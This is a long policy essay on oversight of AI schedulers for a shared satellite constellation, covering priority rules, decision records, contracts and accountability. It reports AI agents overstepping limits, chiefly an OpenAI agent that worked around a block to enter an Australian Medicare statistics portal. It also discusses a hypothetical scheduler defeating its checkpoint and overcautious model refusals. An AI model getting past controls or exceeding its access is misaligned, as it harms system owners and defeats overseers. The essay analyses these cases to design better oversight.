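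The law can be hard to apply to AI because legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when a person does it and harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. One request for a picture of one street may break no law, while an agent that requested pictures of every street in a city every hour could keep the city's whole population under surveillance. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. The law may therefore have to change, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt.

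A law-following agent would also need accurate information. A leader could tell it that the people in the pictures are terrorists, or that a court has approved the surveillance, and it might have no way to check. A leader who controls the system could have the agent retrained. An over-cautious agent might instead refuse a lawful request for flood pictures because they show private houses. It seems reasonable to have agents refuse plainly illegal requests and refer doubtful ones to a person, but that person must be outside the leader's control.

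The partners can plan for this by deciding how many people must approve any new use of the constellation, and by keeping people in those posts even when an AI agent could do the work more cheaply. These people should not all answer to the same superior. A defence minister could replace most of his own staff with obedient agents and dismiss anyone who complained, but he could not do that to an ally's liaison officer, who takes her orders from another government and can alert it.

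## Rules for sharing scarce satellites when decisions are too fast for people

The ally's liaison officer may pause a diversion for 15 minutes while she telephones her government. Some decisions are too fast for a call. A communications link can fill up within a second, and a missile defence system may have only a minute or two to respond to a launch. For these cases the partners need allocation rules, fixed in advance, that determine who gets a scarce resource when demands conflict.

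### How a setting decides who is served

Suppose the three partners also share a communications link that carries 100 megabits a second. Its software sends the ministry's traffic first, then the disaster agency's, then the ally's. On a quiet day they want 30, 25 and 20 megabits, so everything gets through regardless of the order. During a flood and a naval alert they want 60, 50 and 40. The ministry gets 60, the agency gets 40 and the ally gets nothing. The engineer who chose the order a year earlier probably thought of it as routine configuration, and nobody had a reason to object until the link was full.

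A rule that looks fairer still leaves one partner worse off. If the partners guarantee each other 20 megabits and apply the priority order only to the remaining capacity, the ally gets 20 and the ministry keeps its 60, but the agency drops from 40 to 20 during a flood.

Service tiers are set by contract, so when the network is busy, customers who pay for a higher tier keep their speed, while a hospital's connection on the ordinary plan slows down regardless of how many patients it has. Geographic limits list the areas where terminals may connect, so a military unit that advances beyond those areas loses its connection. Thresholds for releasing imagery determine who may see an image, how detailed it may be and how soon they get it. For example, a 1996 US law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those already on the commercial market, and for many years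 regulators set the limit at two metres.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not reach these settings, as *Decisions without deciders*, the essay in The Space Review, points out.

### The case for writing the judgement down beforehand

Missile defence is the best example for people who want rules to decide. Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, is to combine large numbers of sensors, space-based interceptors and software that manages the battle at machine speed, with a demonstration in 2028. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. To hit it in that time, an interceptor must launch early, which leaves a minute or two to detect the missile, track it and decide whether to fire. The software must also choose which sensors follow which missile and which sensors' data to send first. People could not approve those choices one at a time, so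 they can only exercise judgement through rules they write beforehand. The engineers now drawing up Golden Dome's requirements will write such rules whether or not anyone debates them, and changing the rules later will cost more.

A satellite may also need to protect itself. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, with seconds to dodge an approaching object. People cause most of the delay in responding, because they have to notice the threat, analyse it and obtain approval. The essay attributes the delay largely to signal travel time, but that is only about 0.12 seconds each way. Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, since a satellite that has lost its link to the ground cannot receive instructions. The essay cites no real case in which a satellite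 had only seconds, and objects sharing an orbit often approach slowly enough for operators to follow them for hours.

Large constellations also produce more decisions than crews can handle. In *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms*, Poole, Bettinger and Reith (2021) explained that to move a satellite, one operator usually writes the commands, several colleagues review them, and another operator sends them at the next contact. The researchers concluded that this process could not manage thousands of satellites without far more staff, money and ground equipment. But much of the work they wanted to automate was housekeeping, such as keeping each satellite in its place. The case for automating housekeeping only weakly supports automating diversions, because a satellite that corrects its own position takes nothing away from anyone.

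Rules agreed in advance also help when people have time to decide. Partners who negotiate in calm conditions can each argue for their own needs and see what they have conceded, whereas an officer deciding alone at night may favour whichever partner called last.

### The case for keeping a person

People who write rules in advance cannot foresee every situation. They may have planned for a flood and for a naval alert, but not for both on the same night. A person who sees such a combination can at least recognise that the rule doesn't fit.

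An opponent can also learn a fixed rule and exploit it. If floods always outrank the strait, someone who wants the strait unwatched could feed false river levels to the disaster agency. An officer might question reports of a rising river when there has been no rain.

Automatic moves can mislead other governments too. *Decisions without deciders* warns that an adversary may have to judge American intentions from a process that even Americans find hard to reconstruct. A government sometimes benefits from keeping its intentions vague, but it gains little when its own officials cannot explain its behaviour.

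Allies and civilians have a further claim to a human decision, because they may lose a service under a rule they never agreed to. A duty officer can call an ally, learn what it would lose, offer it a later satellite pass and hear its complaint afterwards. If a rule automatically cuts off a hospital's connection, the hospital has no one to ask for an exception.

### Where the two sides really differ

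People disagree partly because they have different cases in mind, such as a missile attack that leaves a minute to decide or a flood that may leave an hour. The time available runs from when a conflict appears to the last moment a command would still help. If a satellite reaches the river in 40 minutes and the ground station needs ten to send the command, the duty officer has 30 minutes to decide, so speed does not justify leaving her out.

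The partners could let a rule decide without human review only when fewer than five minutes remain to make the decision. The checkpoint should measure this time with its own clock and flag any request the scheduler has held back. Otherwise the scheduler could delay a request until nobody had time to review it.

Reversibility matters as much as time. Software that slows one user's video for ten seconds can restore it, so a wrong choice does little harm. Nobody can recall an interceptor after it strikes, or photograph a ship that left the strait an hour ago. The two sides should easily agree to use a rule for quick, reversible choices and a person for slow, permanent ones, but they will still disagree about choices that are both quick and permanent. Requiring a person for those choices will let some missiles through, while relying on a rule may one day lead the system to fire at something harmless.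 The two-sensor check that the US military applies to missile warnings would reduce the second risk, though it takes some time.

They also differ over who answers for the result. Supporters of rules say the person who approved the rule does, but this works only if investigators can identify that person. A year after the approval, a contractor may have adjusted a threshold, an engineer may have retrained the model, and the officer who signed the original may have retired. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes "deferred accountability", in which a satellite that loses contact records each decision securely and its commanders audit the record when contact returns. The record would show what the satellite did, but to establish who was responsible for the rule, the commanders would also need to know who approved each version of it.

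### A priority table for the twelve satellites

The three partners might agree on a table like this one. The limits in the scheduler's grant still apply.

| Rank | Use of a satellite | May take a satellite from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning of an armed attack on any partner | Ranks 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Pictures for a declared disaster | Ranks 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Watches assigned by a partner's armed forces | Rank 4 |
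| 4 | Routine surveys, such as crops and coastlines | None |

Most people would find this order reasonable. It settles requests for crop surveys immediately, and it stops the ministry from describing every patrol as more urgent than a flood.

On the third day of the flood, the disaster agency asks for another picture of a valley that rescuers emptied the day before. The request has rank 2 because the disaster declaration is still in force. At the same moment, the ministry loses contact with a patrol boat carrying 14 sailors and wants the satellite above the strait to keep looking for it. The search counts as a military watch, which has a lower priority at rank 3, so the scheduler turns the camera to the empty valley. No officer sees the decision, because the scheduler's standing grant lets it reassign one satellite for less than six hours.

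The partners cared about danger to life, but they ranked requests by the kind of agency making them. If they put danger to life at the top, every agency would have a reason to claim it. A more useful change would be to send conflicts between ranks 2 and 3 to the duty officer whenever time allows. If the satellite is 25 minutes from the valley, she can ask the agency whether anyone is still there.

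### Three records and three contract terms

Someone looking into the patrol boat's case would need to know what the scheduler had in front of it. In August 2026, *Decisions without deciders* proposed that systems making such choices keep three records:

- The state the system observed, and how confident it was. This lets a reviewer distinguish a bad decision from a sensible one based on bad information.
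- The options available and the score each received, since nobody can judge a choice without knowing the alternatives.
- The version of the model in use at that moment, because engineers retrain models and adjust thresholds.

The essay rejects explanations that a second AI model writes afterwards, because they may be plausible without being true. Ordinary logs would also be inadequate, because they usually record what happened but not what the system weighed.

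The cost of storing a full record is a weak objection for a constellation this small. If the scheduler compares all twelve satellites for each of its 2,000 daily changes, it scores 24,000 options, which at two kilobytes each comes to 48 megabytes a day. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full record would show an ally how the ministry ranks its targets. The partners may need a trusted reviewer who can see all of it.

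The essay is too optimistic in saying that the fix needs no research. Planning software that calculates a score for every satellite can easily save the scores. But a large language model may name one satellite without scoring the others, and if it writes down scores on request, they may not be what determined its choice. The partners could avoid this by having conventional software produce and score the options, and letting the model work only on the inputs. The essay cites a 2024 framework that applies explicit legal constraints and returns a set of permitted options.

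To make suppliers keep such records, the essay would have the Pentagon put three requirements into its contracts:

- Decision provenance. A system with a critical allocation job must produce a record of its inputs, the rule or model it used, the alternatives it considered and the authority it claimed. The Pentagon would ask for this in its request for proposals, score it when choosing a supplier, and see it demonstrated before accepting the system.
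- Priorities agreed in peacetime. Contracts for satellite services would define tiers and the conditions for overriding them, and would compensate commercial parties that lose revenue when the government exercises its priority.
- A named authority who can order, override and answer for allocation decisions in a declared emergency, on a legal basis settled beforehand.

According to the essay, the Pentagon could impose all three with its existing powers, and suppliers would find one clear requirement easier to price than rules imposed after an inquiry. These claims are reasonable, but the essay reports no trial of the package. The records would identify the model and the authority it claimed, but they need not identify who chose the ranking. In the patrol boat's case, the partners would learn that the table ranked disasters above military watches, but not who had agreed to that. Adding the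 names of the people who approved each version would take almost no extra work.

### How telephone networks already do this

US telephone companies have worked under similar rules for decades. Under Telecommunications Service Priority, an organisation with an emergency role registers its important lines in advance and receives a priority level for each. After a storm, the telephone company must repair those lines before others. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives officials an access code that improves their chance of completing a call on a congested network without cutting off calls already in progress.

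In both, as in the essay's plan, officials assign priority before the emergency, so engineers in a flooded exchange do not have to decide whether a hospital matters more than a bank. *Decisions without deciders* adds that such obligations bind the operator and survive a change of ownership. That would matter for satellites, because an operator may be sold after it signs a contract but before the crisis the contract was meant for.

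The comparison with telephone priority has limits. On a congested telephone network, an official can take the next free circuit and the person who was waiting gets a later one. A satellite camera cannot photograph the strait and the river at once, and whoever is refused may not get another chance. Telephone priority also rarely requires judgement, since a registered line is either working or not. Its long use is good evidence that governments can agree on tiers in peacetime and make companies honour them, but weaker evidence that the tiers would suit a crisis nobody had foreseen.

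### A European duty that has not yet begun

*Decisions without deciders* also gives Europe as an example, but it wrongly states that duties for high-risk AI systems, including automatic recording of events throughout a system's life, took full effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for systems built into products such as medical devices or machinery begin on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidance before the duties began.

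The delay makes little difference to armed forces, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A shared constellation's scheduler that also serves a civilian disaster agency may fall under the Act, because it is not used exclusively for those purposes. Record-keeping duties would apply only if the scheduler also met the definition of a high-risk system, which for infrastructure mainly covers safety components in fields such as road traffic, electricity and water supply. An imaging scheduler does not clearly fit that definition, so the partners should require record-keeping in their own agreement.

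### When a company controls the service

An agreement among governments is not enough if a company runs the system. SpaceX's satellite communications network, Starlink, became essential to Ukraine's armed forces soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and people still dispute what the company did with it that year.

In September 2023, Walter Isaacson, the biographer of SpaceX head Elon Musk, wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea, and that this had stopped a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's.

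In July 2025, Reuters reported a different episode. Three people familiar with the order said Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Staff reportedly deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian sources told Reuters that troops lost communications and failed to encircle a Russian position. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, and Musk had earlier said he would never turn Starlink off in Ukraine.

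In the corrected account of Crimea, a geographic limit was already in place and Musk declined to change it. In the reported account of Kherson, he changed the limit during a battle. A soldier whose terminal won't connect cannot tell which has happened. No public record settles the dispute over Kherson, which is a practical reason to keep decision records that customers can inspect. The essay's peacetime contract would also have helped by specifying where the service had to work and who could restrict it. The Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine until June 2023.

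### When a company sets limits on an AI model

The AI company Anthropic used a different kind of control, its terms of use, which prohibited military users from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the company that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and in March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

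Much of the court case concerned how far Anthropic could control the military's use of Claude. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, see what the military asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once it was in service. Pentagon official Emil Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could not wait for such a call during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. On 27 August, she struck down the designation before her, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company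 for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found no retaliation and thought it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Its result differed from Lin's partly because it applied a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the appeals court's covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both.

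On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing. Lin's injunction against the first designation remains in force, but the second still allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

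The appeals court seems right on the narrow point that training is a form of control. Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic cannot change a customer's service during a battle, but the way it trains Claude affects which requests the model will refuse months later. The evidence that this endangered operations was weaker. The court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

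The Pentagon's side still has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who doesn't know what a model will refuse cannot plan around it. But the appeals court's reasoning could reach many other suppliers. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

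Agents that refuse illegal orders also create a problem, because an officer in the middle of an operation may be unable to tell a justified refusal from a malfunction. The partners could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the scheduler's supplier to list the tasks its model will decline, testing those refusals before the model enters service, and keeping conventional scheduling software ready to take over. The contract should require notice and a new test before the supplier puts any added restriction into service.

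## What counts as a bypass, and what the incidents of 2026 show

Good contracts and tested models make a wrongful diversion less likely, but three satellites could still leave the strait without anyone's approval. That would be a bypass, which is an action that takes effect when the control intended for it has not worked. Someone may have broken through the control, set it up wrongly or switched it off, or nobody may have built it. Different people should be held responsible in each case, so investigators have to establish what happened to the control before they blame anyone.

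### Five kinds of bypass

Suppose investigators find three cameras on the river and a grant that covers only one.

An investigation may find that no control existed. The grant limits the scheduler to one satellite at a time, but the tasking software accepts any command the scheduler sends, and there is no checkpoint between them. The officials who put the scheduler into service should answer for this, even if it ignored its instructions, because they relied on the scheduler to obey and had no means of enforcing the limit.

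A control may exist but have the wrong settings. An engineer might type a limit of three satellites instead of one, or leave the shared priority table off the list of things the checkpoint protects. The checkpoint then works as configured and lets the diversions through. The engineer shares responsibility with whoever was supposed to check the settings.

People also waive working controls for convenience. Duty officers tired of refusals might turn the limit off during a busy week and forget to turn it back on, or one officer might lend a colleague her login so he can supply both approvals. These officers knew the rule and should answer for breaking it, as should any superior who knew about the habit or who made the rule impossible to follow by leaving one person to do two people's work.

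A lawful emergency override also stops the control, but openly and under a power agreed beforehand. An emergency grant is different because the checkpoint stays on and enforces the grant's terms. The partners might let the duty officer suspend the limit when lives are in danger, provided she records her reason. If she does so during the flood, she has broken no rule, but she must still explain her judgement, and the ministry may conclude that she was wrong about the strait. If nobody ends the override when the water goes down, it becomes a waiver.

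Finally, the agent may get past a control that was correctly set and switched on. The checkpoint blocks a second diversion, and the scheduler finds and exploits a weakness in it. Nobody can hold the scheduler to account, so investigators must examine the supplier who trained and tested it, the operators who gave it access, and anyone who knew about the weakness and didn't fix it. If an intruder or an employee steered the agent, that person should be held responsible first.

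Officials and suppliers both have reasons to prefer this last explanation, because everyone else looks like a victim if the agent broke through a sound control. A missing or badly set control traces back to somebody's decision. Both accounts can be true of the same incident. Suppose the partners told the scheduler not to change the priority table, but no software prevented it, and the scheduler raised the flood's rank. The scheduler disobeyed an instruction, and its disobedience moved two cameras because the partners had failed to build a control.

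Most systems have several controls between an agent and a resource, and each can fail in a different way during the same incident. Classifying each failed control therefore makes more sense than giving the incident a single label.

### Two failures without any AI

In early 2025, Marko Elez, an engineer working at the US Treasury for President Trump's cost-cutting team, was supposed to have read-only access to a system that federal agencies use to submit payments. In a sworn statement to a federal court in New York, a senior official of the Treasury's payments bureau said staff discovered on 6 February that they had mistakenly given Elez permission to change data the day before, and corrected the error. As far as the official could tell, Elez never knew he had the permission and had used the system only in a supervised session. A forensic review was still under way at the time.

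The wrong permission was a configuration error, since somebody had set the existing read-only limit incorrectly. Cutting corners probably contributed. The judge in the case, Jeannette Vargas, later criticised how hastily the Treasury had brought the team in, and hurried staff tend to skip the second check that would catch a wrong setting. The case shows how easily a limit can be lost, but it isn't evidence of harm, since no payment is known to have changed.

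The loss of the Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 is a clearer case of a waiver. NASA's catalogue of space missions traces the loss to an error in commands that controllers sent on 29 and 30 August 1988. The commands switched off the thrusters that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, the batteries ran down, and the probe missed its next scheduled contact on 2 September. Histories of the mission add that a technician had left a single character out of a command, and that staff sent it even though the computer meant to check commands before transmission was out of order.

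If those accounts are right, the machine was broken but the rule still applied, and the controllers chose to proceed without following it. For the twelve satellites, it would be safer to send no new diversions while the checkpoint is down. Existing assignments would stand unless a recorded override changed them. Each satellite's own limits on the commands it will carry out also matter, because Phobos 1 carried out a command that was bound to disable it.

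### An agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented AI case of 2026 began in June, when OpenAI had an internal agent research a routine question about medical spending in Australia. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that the agency Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme.

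Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "sought ways around the blockage" when the website blocked it, The Indian Express reported. The agent got in, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the portal's security to a fence rather than a fortress. The portal holds aggregate figures, such as immunisation statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

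OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost two months. On Australian time, the agent got in early on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. It notified the government on 10 September, after another 29 days, or 83 in total. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) gives the usual dates of 18 June, 11 August and 10 September, which mix American and Australian time and so make the second gap 30 days. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing its agents' past activity after other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

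The notice was an email to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Stone quotes a senior government figure who said the company's representatives already had officials' phone numbers, which they used for lobbying. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, and said he did not know what Altman knew at the time.

The government was also slow. Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, more than five days after OpenAI's warning. They rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and Albanese made it public in New York on 23 September. The agency had reason to be better prepared, because the national auditor, the ANAO,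 had earlier audited cyber incident management and the agency had agreed to ten of the audit's recommendations.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notice in future, regular updates and a review of agents' test activity back to November 2025.

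The public still has no official account of why the controls failed. Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. On 10 November, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The emails the government tabled on 23 November cover the response far more fully than the breach.

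In its media release, the government called the intruder "a rogue AI agent". That description fits one control, the portal's own barriers, which a weakness in the portal allowed the agent to get past. OpenAI's usual safeguards were absent, and whether that counts as a missing control or a waived one depends on what the company's rules required for internal tests. The company's monitoring also raised no alarm for 54 days. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not monitoring tests well enough, and that the company ignored them. If so, people at OpenAI tolerated a gap they knew about, and calling the agent rogue describes only part of what happened.

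### Incidents at US agencies

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. These incidents are less serious than the Australian one, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

OpenAI confirmed two incidents. In one, an agent reached US Census Bureau data through access that OpenAI acknowledged the agent should not have used, although the company said the data was neither classified nor sensitive. In the terms used for the satellites, the agent had permission but no authority. In the other, agents copied public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, the company said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no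 change to the SEC's systems.

The SEC case may not be a bypass of a government control, since the information was public. OpenAI still judged some of the agents' behaviour inappropriate, so the agents may have broken the company's standards without breaking the regulator's.

In a third incident, still unresolved, OpenAI was investigating whether an agent had tried to get into the website of the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights without authorisation. The department said its own review had found no sign that its website or databases were affected, according to Gulf News, which relayed reporting by *The Washington Post*.

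Transluce, an AI safety research company, identified other suspicious agent activity involving websites associated with the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and nobody has confirmed whose agents they were. Activity involving a website associated with the Navy does not show that an agent reached military systems such as ships or satellites.

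### No confirmed case involving a satellite

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent diverting a satellite or getting into a military command system. The confirmed incidents of 2026 involved websites and company systems that anyone on the internet could connect to. These tend to have weaker protection than a satellite's command link, and an agent that gets past it has not shown that it can bypass a control that requires a signing key it does not hold.

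This is only moderately reassuring. Services Australia might never have noticed an intruder in its own portal, so other agencies may have missed intruders too, and a government that found an agent in a satellite network would probably classify the discovery. An agent also doesn't need the command link if it can edit a shared priority table. Such tables, like request forms and customer accounts, can run on ordinary office and web software, which is more like the Medicare portal than a satellite's radio.

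The incidents show that some capable agents, when a barrier blocks them from completing a harmless task, will look for a way around it. Nobody instructed the Australian agent to break in. The UK tests of August 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, support the same conclusion. But these were internal or experimental agents with some safeguards turned off, so ordinary commercial agents are probably less likely to behave this way.

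The incidents also don't give a reliable rate of bypasses. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The proportion of bad runs may well be tiny, but it can still matter to an agency that uses agents constantly. The scheduler makes about 730,000 changes a year. If it got past a control once in every 100,000 changes, the partners would face about seven bypasses a year and would need to hear about each one quickly.

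### Who has to tell the government, and how soon

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such notice was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to give it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Many existing laws put the duty to report a breach on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system. This works when the organisation discovers a breach by an unknown intruder, but it works badly when an AI company knows what its agent did and the organisation has noticed nothing.

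A few laws require AI developers to report incidents, but only a narrow set of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to property or the lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. These are mostly cases involving injury, death or a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent reading files on a statistics server probably meets neither definition. Even if it did, the developer would report to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento, and neither law clearly requires anyone to tell the agency whose server it was.

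Australia plans to go further. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report promptly, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber attack. Albanese has promised a regulator and a bill in 2027. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 may set out how companies should give notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the deadline for giving notice is unclear. The review also raised possible criminal penalties.

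Until such laws take effect, much depends on what companies promise. During an earlier episode, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the company had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In mid-September OpenAI published its own reporting framework with six example cases. They did not include the Australian incident, which the company had known about for a month.

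Under the framework, OpenAI will publicly report incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to a news report quoted in an Australian ministerial staffer's email. If the longer period had applied and started on 12 August, OpenAI would have gone public by 28 August, 13 days before the email it sent. But OpenAI decides whether an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs, so it has considerable control over its deadline.

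Fast public disclosure can also do harm by revealing a weakness before the owner has repaired it. When the staffer asked about the framework, Services Australia's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to fix the portal, or the government may have wanted to announce the news itself. Telling the owner first and the public later would meet the legitimate need for repair time, provided the date for telling the public is fixed.

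OpenAI has a separate policy for reporting weaknesses in other people's software. The *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company, in some circumstances, to inform third parties such as national cyber agencies without the software owner's consent, but does not require it to. In the Medicare case, nobody told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, until 15 September, when it heard from within the government. The email seems to have followed the pattern of a tip about a software flaw, which an agency checks in its own time, although it was a report of an intrusion.

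### A deadline cannot start until somebody looks

Kwon's reason for waiting has some merit. A company that reports every oddity will raise false alarms, and agencies with small security teams will spend days on them. Stone asked how much staff time the Medicare investigation had taken, and nobody could tell him. A duty to report therefore needs a threshold. Suspected access to non-public government data seems a fair one, since an agency would nearly always want to know about it.

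Even a strict deadline would have shortened only the smaller part of the Australian delay. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. Most of the wait came before OpenAI had noticed anything. A duty that begins on discovery may also discourage companies from searching, since they would have to report only what they find. Legislators would need to pair it with duties to monitor agents while they run and to keep logs long enough for a later review to find what the monitors missed. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) gave the review a scope broad enough to allow for this, covering reporting thresholds and systems as well as AI firms' obligations.

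### Who holds the evidence

The agency's logs can show what arrived at its server. The AI company's logs can also show what task the agent had, what it tried elsewhere, and whether its safeguards were on. Stone argues that holding almost all of this evidence gives AI companies enormous power over the response and lets them obscure their liability.

The Australian emails support him, at least on the response. On 18 September, Services Australia's staff were still checking their logs to make sure the agent had done no more than OpenAI's notice described. They had no independent account to compare with the company's. That same day, officials told their minister that there was "currently no evidence" of access to patient records, which OpenAI had also said in its email. The statement may well be true, but the officials were not independently confirming it.

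Handing over the logs would not fully solve the problem, because few agencies could search them. OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company also uses its own AI models to help search, and these may miss the kind of behaviour that their developers missed when training them. An agency would do better to ask for the records of the few runs that touched its systems, and to have an independent specialist check how the company selected them.

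The three partners have an easier task because they can settle these questions with the scheduler's supplier before anything goes wrong. They could require the supplier to copy the scheduler's full logs, as it runs, to a store that neither the supplier nor the scheduler can alter. The supplier should telephone the duty desks of all three partners within 24 hours of suspecting that the scheduler has got past a control, even if it doesn't yet know what happened. The ministry first needs to know that the strait may be unwatched, and it can turn a satellite back long before anyone works out why the camera moved.

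## Who answers inside government when a control fails

Once the cameras are back on the strait, the ministry will want to know who answers for the gap. Investigators can use the five kinds of bypass to decide where to look, but these categories do not determine who inside government must explain the failure or who deserves blame for it, and these may be different people.

### Causing, explaining and deserving blame

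Suppose an engineer follows an approved work order and loads a priority table that contains a mistake, causing the scheduler to turn a camera away from the strait. The engineer helped cause the gap in coverage, but the official who approved the table has to explain it, because approving tables is her job. Either of them deserves blame only if a careful person with the same time and information would have caught the mistake.

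An official may even have to explain a failure she had no part in, because accountability comes with the post. If a new head of operations takes over the day after the flood, parliament will question her about it, though she is to blame only for what she herself did or failed to do.

Confusing the duty to explain a failure with blame for it does harm. Officials who think that explaining a failure means confessing to it will say as little as they can. And if everyone assumes that a failure needs explaining only when someone is guilty, an accident without a culprit may go unexamined and happen again.

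### The argument that nobody is to blame

Some philosophers think that AI can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
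2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users could neither control nor foresee.
3. When such an act does harm, no maker or user deserves blame for it.
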